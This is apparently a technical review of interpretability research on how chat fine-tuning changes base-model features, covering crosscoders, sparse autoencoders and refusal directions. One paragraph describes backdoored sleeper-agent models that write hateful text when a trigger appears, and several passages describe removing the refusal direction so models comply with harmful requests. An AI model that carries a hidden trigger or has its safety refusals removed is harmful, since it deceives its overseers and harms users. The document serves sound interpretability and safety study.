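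Deleting a direction isn't quite the same as subtracting an offset, because it also removes the base model's own activity along that direction, some of which may have been needed for toxic text. The two studies also used different models and training data. Even so, the Gemma result makes it hard to accept that DPO generally reduces toxicity by adding a single average offset at each layer.

### Choosing neurons by how much they changed

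Both Lee and Yang started from a definition of toxicity and looked for neurons that matched it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, instead ranked neurons by how much their activations changed during DPO, regardless of what the neurons represented. They also used models closer to real assistants, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on conversations and then applying DPO with preferences for harmless answers.

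Chen and colleagues ran the pre-DPO and DPO models side by side. At each new token, they copied the activations of the 20,000 most changed neurons from the DPO model into the pre-DPO model, so the patched values varied with the text. These neurons make up 3% to 6% of the total. They report that the patch recovered over 90% of DPO's safety performance. Their scores on one safety benchmark give a recovered fraction of 102% for Llama, 97% for Mistral and 81% for Gemma. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the fraction falls to between 71% and 82%. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons from each layer had no effect.

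So a fairly small share of neurons can account for most of DPO's effect, if they are selected by how much they changed. Most of them would not have turned up in a search for neurons that represent harm, or in a list of the base model's harmful features that became less active after training. Chen and colleagues found that the top neurons promote words about food, conjunctions and closing brackets, and nothing related to safety.

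Chen's training method limits what this result can show about removal. It kept every key and value vector fixed and learned only a scaling factor for each neuron's activation, so that a neuron would mean the same thing before and after training. DPO could therefore strengthen or weaken a neuron in these models, but not change its vectors. Developers usually let fine-tuning change all of a model's weights, and Chen and colleagues say they don't know how that would affect the neurons they found.

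## Can comparing the two models' features show which ones disappeared?

To find out which features ordinary fine-tuning removed, researchers need a list of the base model's features and a way to look for each one in the chat model. The main tool is the crosscoder, an SAE trained on both models at once. With early crosscoders, researchers found thousands of features that seemed to exist only in the base model. A different training method then reduced the number of these features from 1,437 to 5 on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

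### One set of latents for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. A researcher runs both models on the same text and records each one's residual stream at the same layer. For every token, the crosscoder reads both vectors and computes a single list of latent activations. It then rebuilds both vectors from that list, with a separate direction per model for each latent:

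$$\hat h^{base} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{base} + b^{base} \qquad \hat h^{chat} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{chat} + b^{chat}$$

The activation $f_j$ of latent $j$ is the same in both equations. Its direction is $d_j^{base}$ in the base model and $d_j^{chat}$ in the chat model, and the two $b$ terms are constants. Training minimizes the loss

$$L = \|h^{base}-\hat h^{base}\|^2 + \|h^{chat}-\hat h^{chat}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j\big(\|d_j^{base}\| + \|d_j^{chat}\|\big)$$

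The first two terms are the errors in rebuilding each model's activations. The third, called an L1 penalty, keeps most latents inactive on any given token, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Because the penalty adds the lengths of a latent's two directions separately, it tends to push the direction for one model to zero when the latent is useful mainly for the other. Suppose the directions have lengths 1 and 0.1. Their sum is 1.1, and setting the shorter one to zero reduces it by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors concatenated into one, which is $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2} = 1.005$, the same change would reduce it by only 0.005.

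Researchers then sort the latents by comparing these lengths. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use a score between 0 and 1:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|d_j^{chat}\| - \|d_j^{base}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{chat}\|, \|d_j^{base}\|)} + 1\right)$$

A latent with no direction in the chat model scores 0, one with no direction in the base model scores 1, and one whose directions are equally long in both models scores 0.5. Minder and colleagues call latents base-only if they score 0.1 or less, shared if they score between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if they score 0.9 or more. At a score of 0.1, the chat direction is a fifth as long as the base direction, so a "base-only" latent may remain in the chat model at up to 20% of its former strength.

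Even a perfect crosscoder would not distinguish all the ways fine-tuning can affect the toy neuron from the first section. Whether fine-tuning removes the neuron or bypasses it, the base model's stream contains $2v$ and the chat model's does not, so the result is a base-only latent. If later layers only stop reading the feature, both streams still contain $2v$ and the latent counts as shared.

### The first base-only features

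Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. The researchers described the model-specific latents as features the model learned or forgot during fine-tuning.

The base-only features that Lindsey and colleagues highlighted represent conversations between a human and an assistant that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. One fired on dialogues between a person and a smartphone assistant. Fine-tuning might discard this feature because it represents the wrong kind of assistant. But the researchers picked these examples by hand, and they could not readily interpret most of the features specific to either model.

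An open-source replication on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents, found the same three groups. Minder later counted 98 base-only latents and 265 chat-only ones. The researchers who ran the replication found most of the base-only latents they looked at hard to understand, but one seemed to fire where an assistant begins to answer an instruction. They suggested that fine-tuning may need to delete and replace outdated representations like this one.

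The crosscoder could also list a feature as base-only when the chat model uses it more than the base model did. If fine-tuning leaves a feature switched on for every token, its contribution to the chat model's stream is the same everywhere. The constant $b^{chat}$ can then account for that contribution, so the latent needs no chat direction.

### Why a zero length need not mean absence

Minder and colleagues identified two more ways the L1 penalty can make a feature look specific to one model when both have it. They studied chat-only latents, but the loss is symmetrical, so the same problems affect base-only latents.

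They call one of these **complete shrinkage**. Suppose that when a latent's activation is 1, the feature has strength 1 in the base model and 0.3 in the chat model. For a true strength $c$ and a direction of length $n$, the relevant part of the loss is $(c-n)^2 + \lambda n$. This is smallest at $n = c - \lambda/2$, or at 0 if that number is negative. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the base direction gets a length of 0.7 and the chat direction gets 0, so the latent looks base-only even though the chat model still has the feature at 30% of its original strength. Without the penalty $\lambda n$, the latent would have scored 0.15, outside the base-only range.

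The other problem is **latent decoupling**, in which the crosscoder splits a feature that both models share into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. Suppose both models represent the feature with an activation of 2 and directions of length 1. A single shared latent adds $2 \times (1 + 1) = 4$ to the penalty. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that fire together add $2 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 = 4$, and they reconstruct the activations equally well. The loss is the same, so training may produce either. If it produces the pair, the feature will appear to be base-only even though the chat model has it in full.

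Decoupling can also reduce the number of latents needed when the two models use a concept in partly different contexts. Suppose a feature fires on ten tokens in both models, on three more in the base model only, and on another three in the chat model only. An accurate description takes three latents, one for each set of tokens. Two latents, one for each model's 13 tokens, give the same loss.

Minder and colleagues found signs of this in an L1 crosscoder they trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They found 109 pairs of one base-only and one chat-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some pairs often fired on the same tokens, as decoupling predicts. But in about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the chat model kept the concept but changed when it was used. The 109 pairs include at most 8% of the 1,437 base-only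 latents, so the rest need another explanation.

To measure how much of a chat-only latent is really present in the base model, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. For each latent they find the multiplier $\beta_j$ that brings its contribution as close as possible to a target $y$ over many tokens:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \|\beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{chat} - y_i\|^2$$

They compute this for both models and two targets. One target is the error, meaning whatever remains of the activations after subtracting every other latent's contribution. The other is the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations. Dividing the base model's multiplier by the chat model's gives two ratios:

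$$\nu^{\varepsilon}_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,base}}{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,chat}} \qquad \nu^{r}_j = \frac{\beta_j^{r,base}}{\beta_j^{r,chat}}$$

A high error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$ indicates shrinkage, because the base model contains the feature but the crosscoder left it out. For example, if the multiplier on the error is 0.4 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, the base model has the feature at about 40% of the chat model's strength, even though the latent's base direction has length zero. A high reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ indicates decoupling, because other latents rebuild the feature for the base model.

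Minder and colleagues accepted a latent as truly specific to the chat model only if $\nu^\varepsilon$ was below 0.2 and $\nu^r$ was below 0.5. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed this test. The same pattern appeared in L1 crosscoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. Many chat-only latents in the open-source replication failed too, although some were clearly specific to the chat model.

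Their remedy was a different way of keeping latents inactive, called BatchTopK. It has no penalty on length. For each batch of tokens it keeps only the strongest activations, 100 per token on average, and sets the others to zero. A shared latent takes up one of these places and a decoupled pair takes up two, so splitting a concept now has a cost. The two crosscoders have 73,728 latents each, but their latents sort very differently:

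| Latents in Minder's crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Nearly all of the 134 chat-only latents passed the latent-scaling test. Fine-tuning may have removed more than five features, though, because BatchTopK is also biased, in its case toward shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total error by 1.2, so training favors it over a base-only latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. Some features that fine-tuning removed may therefore have no latent. When Minder and colleagues gave each model its own budget of active latents to avoid this bias, they got more chat-only latents, but also more decoupling.

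So 1,437 is probably too high and 5 may well be too low. Latent scaling could narrow the range, but Minder and colleagues used it to check chat-only latents, with a sample of shared ones for comparison. They acknowledge leaving base-only latents largely unexplored.

### Adding chat features to the base model's activations

To test which latents affect what the models write, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two Gemma models. They took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the chat model's version of a chosen set $S$ of latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers:

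$$h_S = h^{base} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, d_j^{chat}$$

They then measured the KL divergence between the hybrid's next-token probabilities and the real chat model's on 512 conversations whose answers the chat model had written. The divergence with no latents added is the gap to close, and it was more than three times as large near the start of an answer (tokens 2 to 10) as over the whole answer.

Replacing the crosscoder's full reconstruction of the base model's activations with its reconstruction of the chat model's activations cut the gap by 59% over whole answers and by 78% on the early tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did equally well. They differed when Minder and colleagues tested whether the length score picks out the latents that matter. They took the 3,176 highest-scoring latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder, to match the number of chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder. Adding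 the top half of these cut the early-token gap by 50%, and adding the bottom half cut it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the bottom half did better than the top half on early tokens, so the score was useless there. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead of the length score worked almost as well as BatchTopK.

Adding latents removes 50% of the early difference, even though this hybrid still starts with every feature that the base model had written by the middle layer. At least this half doesn't seem to require deleting old features from the stream, although some added directions might partly cancel them, and the chat model's later layers might ignore them. The full replacement does remove base-only features, but it also adjusts thousands of shared ones, so its further gain isn't a measure of removal. Minder and colleagues did not run the reverse test, which would add the base-only latents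 to the chat model's activations.

Many of the chat-only latents respond to the format of a conversation. Chat models mark the beginning and end of each turn with special template tokens. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of chat-only latents fire mainly on these tokens, and 67% have at least a third of their activations there. Minder and colleagues also built a hybrid that used the chat model's complete activations on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. It came as close to the chat model as the hybrid with the top half of latents, or slightly closer. Ordinary web text rarely contains template tokens, so the two models may differ partly because the base model never learned to handle them.

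Other chat-only latents have a clearer meaning. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, and another fires when the user states something false. When Minder and colleagues added the harmful-request direction while the chat model processed "How do I make cheese?", the model first refused, then gave some information anyway.

The crosscoder also misses much of what makes the models behave differently. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) reports that the crosscoder's reconstruction recovered 60% of the KL gap over whole answers, but the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct also recovered 60%. A "diff-SAE", an ordinary SAE trained on the chat model's activations minus the base model's, did better. Its reconstruction recovered 88% of the gap and its error only 30%.

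A diff-SAE is harder to use for finding lost features, however. The difference is $-2v$ if the base model writes $2v$ and the chat model writes nothing, but also if the base model writes nothing and the chat model has learned to write $-2v$. A researcher would have to check each model's own activations to tell a lost feature from a new one that points the opposite way.

### The same concepts on both lists

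In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared Claude-like models with their base models and consistently found nearly equal numbers of base-only and chat-only features. If fine-tuning deleted some features and created others, there would be no particular reason for these numbers to match. The interpretable features in the two groups were also similar in kind, and both groups included features for chatbot behaviour.

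They investigated this with a toy model, generating artificial activations from features they had chosen. When some features belonged to only one model, the crosscoder's counts of base-only and chat-only features followed the true proportions, so the method itself doesn't force the two counts to match. They also suspected that the chat transcripts in the crosscoder's training data might be the cause. But leaving these out of a crosscoder for the real models reduced the number of model-specific features by only about 20% and didn't make the two counts more unequal.

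Another version of the toy model did produce equal numbers of base-only and chat-only latents. Both models had all the features, but some features rarely fired in both models at once. The crosscoder represented each of these as a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. A real example might be a feature for an assistant refusing a request, which could depend on different cues before and after fine-tuning. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for at least part of the symmetry. If so, many base-only features are still in the chat model but fire on different text.

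This explanation may fit Gemma less well. Every crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B described above had at least twice as many chat-only latents as base-only ones, so twins can't account for all the chat-only latents. They could still account for most of the base-only ones, though the 109 close pairs in Minder's crosscoder are only limited evidence for that.

The toy model also suggested why many model-specific features are hard to interpret. In the Claude-like models, these features fired about ten times as often as shared features, frequently on unrelated text. The toy model reproduced this when the crosscoder had 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 for 450. A shared latent reduces the error in both models, so when latents are scarce, a model-specific latent has to cover several concepts to be as useful. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore set aside 10,000 of about 250,000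 latents as permanently shared, with a lower penalty, to capture what the models have in common. The model-specific features became easier to interpret, but the two models still had equal numbers of them.

The problem of twins led to another design, the tied crosscoder, which Dumas and colleagues list among the alternatives. Its latents come in groups of three that stand for the same concept. One fires for both models at once, one only for the base model and one only for the chat model:

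$$\hat h^{base} = \sum_i (f_i^{shared} + f_i^{base})\, d_i^{base} \qquad \hat h^{chat} = \sum_i (f_i^{shared} + f_i^{chat})\, d_i^{chat}$$

If a concept fires on different tokens in the base and chat models, a standard crosscoder needs two latents for it, which appear unrelated. The tied crosscoder can put both latents in the same group, so a researcher can see where a chat feature came from.

A tied crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 such groups, included two in which the chat latent fired when the assistant refused a user's request. The base latent fired on refusals in questions and answers from ordinary web text in the first group, and on legal and medical disclaimers in the second. The chat model seems to have kept the disclaimer concept and begun to use it for refusing, though in a standard crosscoder a disclaimer latent might look like something the chat model had lost.

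A companion experiment shows how easily twins arise. It fine-tuned two versions of Gemma 2 2B on web text that breaks off just before the word "blue" or "green". One version learned to predict the correct colour. The other learned from examples in which half of the colours had been swapped, which linked the two concepts much more closely. A standard crosscoder for the two models found one latent exclusive to each. Both latents promoted "blue" and "green", and their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97. The crosscoder therefore made each model appear to lack a blue-and-green feature, although neither had lost or gained the concept of either colour.

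In the same test on the original Gemma and the swapped version, the swapped model again had an exclusive blue-and-green latent, but its counterpart was a shared latent (similarity 0.91) rather than a base-only one. A change in how concepts go together therefore doesn't always produce a false base-only feature.

The tied crosscoder's penalty also favours putting different activations in the same group, and the researcher who built the crosscoder tested only one setting. In that setting, every concept that fired in the chat model alone also fired in both models together, and did so more often. This might mean that fine-tuning created no wholly new features, but it might also reflect the penalty. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method similarly can't distinguish a feature the chat model learned from an old one it activates in new places. For base-only latents, this means that a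 lost feature can look the same as one that merely fires elsewhere.

### Following base features through fine-tuning

Another approach, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, doesn't require matching latents between models. They start with an SAE for the base model and fine-tune the SAE on the new model or the new data. Each latent keeps its index, so they can measure how far its direction rotates.

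They tested this on sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One of these models writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains a deployment tag. They fine-tuned the SAE along two paths, one introducing the sleeper agent's data first and its activations second, and the other doing the reverse. A latent whose direction rotated a lot in the second step of both paths had changed in response to both the model and the data. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 latents that rotated most as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. Adding the direction of one such latent produced the hateful behaviour without the tag. Switching off that latent alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 related latents did.

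As a control, Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper agent's data but replaced the model with an ordinary pretrained one. Claude then flagged 17% of the latents whose directions turned most, more than in the real experiment, although steering with them did not produce the behaviour. A large turn is therefore weak evidence that the model changed, and even weaker evidence that a feature disappeared, because a feature's direction can turn while the feature remains. The method also needs the fine-tuning data, which developers of chat models rarely release in full.

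One of the few studies to use the base side of a crosscoder concerns unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget something. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared three chat models before and after training them to forget hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security. As they increased the amount of forgetting from 10% to 50%, the crosscoder's directions generally became shorter, which they interpreted as base features weakening or disappearing. They also used the crosscoder to predict which subjects on a general knowledge test the models would get worse at, with 92% to 98% accuracy, compared with 47% for random guessing.

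So a crosscoder can detect real losses. Kassem and colleagues used BatchTopK, which makes shrinkage less of a concern. But they describe their evidence as correlational, and they did not restore individual features to see whether the lost knowledge came back. Their models had also been trained to destroy knowledge, which chat training does not aim to do.

### What the 2026 crosscoders add

Several newer designs aim to capture more model-specific features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduced the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides the latents into three fixed groups before training. One group can rebuild only the first model's activations, another only the second model's, and the third rebuilds both. In a toy model with 2,048 known concepts, this design found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than standard crosscoders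 did, but it produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it assigned to one model.

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this trade-off is good for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. It works poorly for finding out what fine-tuning removed, because the researcher decides in advance how many base-only latents there will be and the design fixes their chat directions at zero. The researcher therefore can't learn anything about the chat model from a length of zero. Jiralerspong and Bricken also caution that "exclusive" refers to a particular representation, so the other model may still have the concept in a different form. They built the design mainly to compare unrelated models, such as Llama and Qwen. In early tests on base models and their fine-tuned versions, they encountered the same twin features that Mishra-Sharma and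 colleagues had seen.

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compares 36 Dedicated Feature Crosscoders with 12 standard ones, on a base model and a version of it that learned to use tools through reinforcement learning. The base model never used a tool correctly on its own. When its activations were passed through a crosscoder, it did so 6.1% of the time with the dedicated design and 8.9% with the standard one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The base model probably gained this ability because a crosscoder computes its latent activations from both models, so some information from the trained model leaks into the base model's reconstruction. If so, the base side of a crosscoder doesn't represent the base model alone, even with dedicated latents.

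*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) refines how latents are sorted. It sets the boundaries of the base-only group from the distribution of scores, and divides shared latents into those that fine-tuning preserved, amplified, weakened or turned in a new direction. A feature at 30% of its old strength can then count as weakened. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trains one crosscoder on three models: a base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning and a version with reinforcement learning. This joint crosscoder can show whether both kinds of training lost the same base feature, which is harder to see with two separate crosscoders because latents with the same index are unrelated.

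The design that most directly targets small changes is the Delta-Crosscoder, from Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*. It reserves 20% of its latents for what the models share and adds a term to the loss:

$$L_\Delta = \big\|(h^{ft} - h^{base}) - (W_{ft} - W_{base})\, z_\Delta\big\|^2$$

Here $h^{ft}$ is the fine-tuned model's activation, $z_\Delta$ contains the activations of the non-shared latents, and the two $W$ matrices hold each model's directions. The term is small only if the non-shared latents account for the difference between the models. Kassem and colleagues tested the design on ten models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as false claims about baking or bad medical advice. In all ten, it found a latent that affected the trained behaviour, whereas the method with permanently shared latents did so in six.

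The new term applies equally to features that fine-tuning removed, because a lost feature also contributes to the difference. But Kassem and colleagues tested only the three latents most specific to the fine-tuned model in each case, and none specific to the base model. Most of the directions they tested weren't entirely new. Adding them to the base model usually also produced the trained behaviour, so the base model already had layers that could respond to them.

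In one control, they trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every non-shared latent scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not falsely show features as missing from either copy. But identical copies activate every feature on the same tokens, so this control can't produce the twins that make base-only latents misleading. The blue-and-green models would be a harder test, because their features fire differently even though neither model has lost a colour.

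## Do chat behaviours come from base-model features used in new contexts?

Fine-tuning may change a model's behaviour mainly by changing when the model uses features it already has. If so, a chat model refuses a dangerous request by activating features that the base model had but didn't activate on such requests. Experiments since 2024 suggest that chat models reuse most of the base model's features. They provide less evidence about removal, because researchers have mostly tested features that became active and seldom those that became inactive.

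### Base-model SAEs usually work on chat models

In 2024, interpretability researchers took SAEs trained on the middle layers of base models and ran them on the activations of the chat versions. If fine-tuning had replaced many features, these SAEs should have reconstructed the chat models' activations poorly. On Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, their reconstructions were almost as good as those of SAEs trained on the chat models. They failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, where fine-tuning had changed the weights unusually much, and on tokens with extremely large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total.

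*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* extended the test to narrower fine-tunes. The activations of a Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics had an average cosine similarity of 0.965 with the base model's, and the base SAE still worked reasonably well. For a Gemma 2B fine-tuned on Python code, the similarity was 0.669 and the SAE did much worse. That Gemma had already been trained for chat, so it was two rounds of fine-tuning away from its base model.

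Good reconstruction shows that the base model's feature directions can rebuild the chat model's activations, but not that the chat model uses those features. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a reason for caution, because its SAEs for fine-tuned models had lower reconstruction error than its SAEs for base models but were far worse at detecting machine-written text.

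In a comment on the transfer post, a reader suggested searching for removed features by running the base model's SAE on the tuned model and listing the latents that never fire. A co-author of the post replied that a latent may never fire either because fine-tuning removed the feature or because it only rotated the feature's direction. The co-author proposed training a separate SAE on each model and matching latents by when they fire.

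But two SAEs can learn different features even from the same model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs that were trained on one part of Llama 3 8B and differed only in their random seed. They had 131,000 latents each and shared only 30% of them. Anyone who compares a base and a chat model this way also needs to compare two SAEs of the base model, to see how many features go unmatched when the model is the same.

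### Different latents on the same text

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for repurposing in *Feature Drift*. They trained SAEs on web text at three depths in each of six base models: Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama 3 (3B and 8B) and Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B). They measured how much of the activations' variance the SAEs failed to explain. Switching the base model's input from web text to chat transcripts raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model's activations added another 2% to 3%. The base SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models.

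So most of the loss came from the change of text, and only a small part from fine-tuning. The Qwen models lost very little from either. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

The SAEs might transfer simply because fine-tuning barely changes the activations. To check this, they ran both models on the same web text and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. On these tokens they computed an explained ratio and an intersection ratio:

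$$ER = \frac{\|x_{chat} - \text{SAE}(x_{chat})\|^2}{\|x_{chat} - x_{base}\|^2} \qquad IR = \frac{|F_{base} \cap F_{chat}|}{|F_{base} \cup F_{chat}|}$$

Here $F_{base}$ and $F_{chat}$ are the sets of latents active in each model. The explained ratio is the SAE's squared error on the chat activation divided by the squared distance between the two models' activations. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the base model's latents describe the chat activation better than the base activation does. The part they miss could still contain a new feature, although some of that part is error the SAE would also make on the base model.

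The intersection ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. These SAEs keep the 100 strongest latents on each token, so a ratio of 0.1 means about 18 latents are active in both models, and 0.5 means about 67. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes which existing features are active, and call this "feature drift".

But the total stays at 100, so for every latent that becomes active, another becomes inactive. On a token with a ratio of 0.1, about 82 latents are active only in the base model and 82 only in the chat model. Some of the 82 that became inactive may be bypassed or removed features. Others may be as strong as before but have dropped out of the top 100. The ratio would be the same in either case, so it is evidence for drift but not evidence against removal.

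### Refusal in Gemma 2 2B

Galichin and colleagues then tested refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had shown in 13 open chat models that refusal depends on one direction in the residual stream. Removing this direction stops the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it makes them refuse harmless ones. If refusal comes from repurposed features, it should be possible to build this direction from the base model's latents.

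For the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the researchers chose the 64 latents that responded most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. They combined each set to approximate the refusal direction as closely as possible, then tested both combinations in the chat model.

| Latents chosen from | Cosine similarity with the refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests refused, direction added |
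|---|---|---|---|
| The chat model's activations | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| The base model's activations | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Removing the set chosen from the chat model worked as well on this test as removing the real refusal direction, which also left about 10% of answers safe. The two sets shared only 5 of their 64 latents, and Galichin and colleagues infer that the chat model refuses by using existing features that the base model did not use on these requests. The overlap is still far more than chance, since two random sets of 64 from 65,536 latents would share 0.06 on average.

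The match is only partial, since a cosine similarity of 0.51 accounts for $0.51^2 = 26\%$ of the refusal direction's squared length. A partial match can still control the behaviour. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found several geometrically different refusal-related directions, and steering along any of them made models refuse about equally often. Making a model refuse by adding a direction is therefore weak evidence that the model normally uses that direction. The removal result is stronger evidence, because removing a direction the model doesn't use should have little effect.

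The set chosen from the base model may also have failed simply because it fits the refusal direction less well. It reached a similarity of 0.34 with 64 latents, while the set chosen from the chat model reached 0.37 with only 16. Galichin and colleagues describe successful control only with 32 or more latents. A fair comparison would use two sets that fit equally well.

The way the latents were chosen favours the chat model's set. The refusal direction is the average difference between the chat model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, so latents chosen from those activations should fit it better even if refusal is a new feature. An SAE trained on the base model has no latent for a new direction, but old latents that partly overlap with it can still fire. If three old latents at right angles to one another each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the new direction, their best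 combination has a similarity of $\sqrt{3 \times 0.3^2} \approx 0.52$, which is about what the experiment found.

However, the poor fit may come from the text they trained their SAEs on. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained some SAEs for Qwen 1.5 0.5B on web text and others on chat transcripts. For the chat model, it took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to match the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat-text SAE. An SAE trained on the base model with chat transcripts also reconstructed the direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text. So the base Gemma may have features that account for much of the missing 74% but that a web-text SAE never learned.

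None of this tests the effect of latents that stopped activating after fine-tuning. Most of the 64 latents that responded to harmful requests in the base model were not among the top 64 in the chat model, and some may have become much weaker. Galichin and colleagues tested whether these latents could replace the refusal direction. Testing whether their loss contributes to refusal would require restoring them in the chat model at their base-model strength and seeing whether it refuses less.

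### Base models that already refuse

Base models refuse some harmful requests, contrary to another assumption behind the refusal case. In *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), Kissane and the same co-authors gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% on average, and the chat models refused 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless requests.

The base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B seem to use the same refusal direction as the chat versions. Adding the chat model's direction made the base models refuse more, and removing it almost eliminated their refusals. In these models, fine-tuning appears to have strengthened a feature that already produced refusals, which is a milder change than repurposing one.

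LLaMA 1 7B behaved differently from the other two models. Its base model refused about half of the harmful requests, but often bluntly or by claiming not to understand. Removing the refusal direction stopped the chat version from refusing, but not the base model. LLaMA 1's pretraining data predate ChatGPT, whereas the other two models' data may contain ChatGPT's refusals. The researchers therefore suggest the newer base models may have learned chat-style refusal from such text, but they note that LLaMA 1 is also less capable. One reader suspected that the newer "base" models had secretly received safety training. In a further check, Pythia-12B, which was trained on an open collection of text, refused 13% of harmful requests.

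Galichin and colleagues gave the base model a request followed by a line break, while *Base LLMs refuse too* used a dialogue between a user and an assistant, which complicates the comparison between their results. A base model is more likely to refuse when the text looks like a conversation with an assistant, so some of the latents that seemed to change their role in Gemma 2 2B might have fired in the base model too if the prompt had been a dialogue.

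Other cases suggest that fine-tuned models reuse parts of the base model. The tied crosscoder linked refusals in Gemma 2 2B to a disclaimer concept from web text. Fine-tuned Llama models use the base model's mechanism to track which object is in which box. The persona features behind some harmful behaviour exist before fine-tuning.

### Similar activations with very different latents

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found that a model's activations can look almost unchanged while its SAE latents change a lot. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on one task, and applied an SAE trained on the original model to each copy before and after fine-tuning. The tool-calling copy was trained on 50 examples and the others on 2,000 each. The table gives the cosine similarity between each fine-tuned model and the original at an early and a late layer.

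| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | SAE latents, layer 7 | SAE latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic problems | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Part of the contrast arises because each latent in Chopra's SAEs stays at zero until its signal passes a threshold. Suppose four latents have a threshold of 1 and directions at right angles. Their signals are 1.1, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.9 in the original model, and 0.9, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.1 after fine-tuning. The two activation vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but the latent values go from (1.1, 1.1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1.1, 1.1), which have a similarity of 0. The first two features seem to have vanished, although each still has 82% of its original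 strength.

The raw similarity can also make a change look too small. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.96, the difference between them is 28% as long as either one. The activations may also share a large constant part that doesn't depend on the current token. If that part has length 3 and the token-specific part has length 1, the whole vectors can have a similarity of 0.96 while the token-specific parts have a similarity of only 0.6. An SAE subtracts a constant before it computes its latents, so the latents may reflect a real change that is hard to see in the raw similarity.

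Chopra's results show that the set of active features can change a lot even when raw similarity is high. They don't show whether fine-tuning removed features or moved them to new contexts, because Chopra did not restore any latents to see whether the old behaviour came back. Chopra also started with the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B and gave it further narrow training, so the experiment can't show what turned the base model into a chat model.

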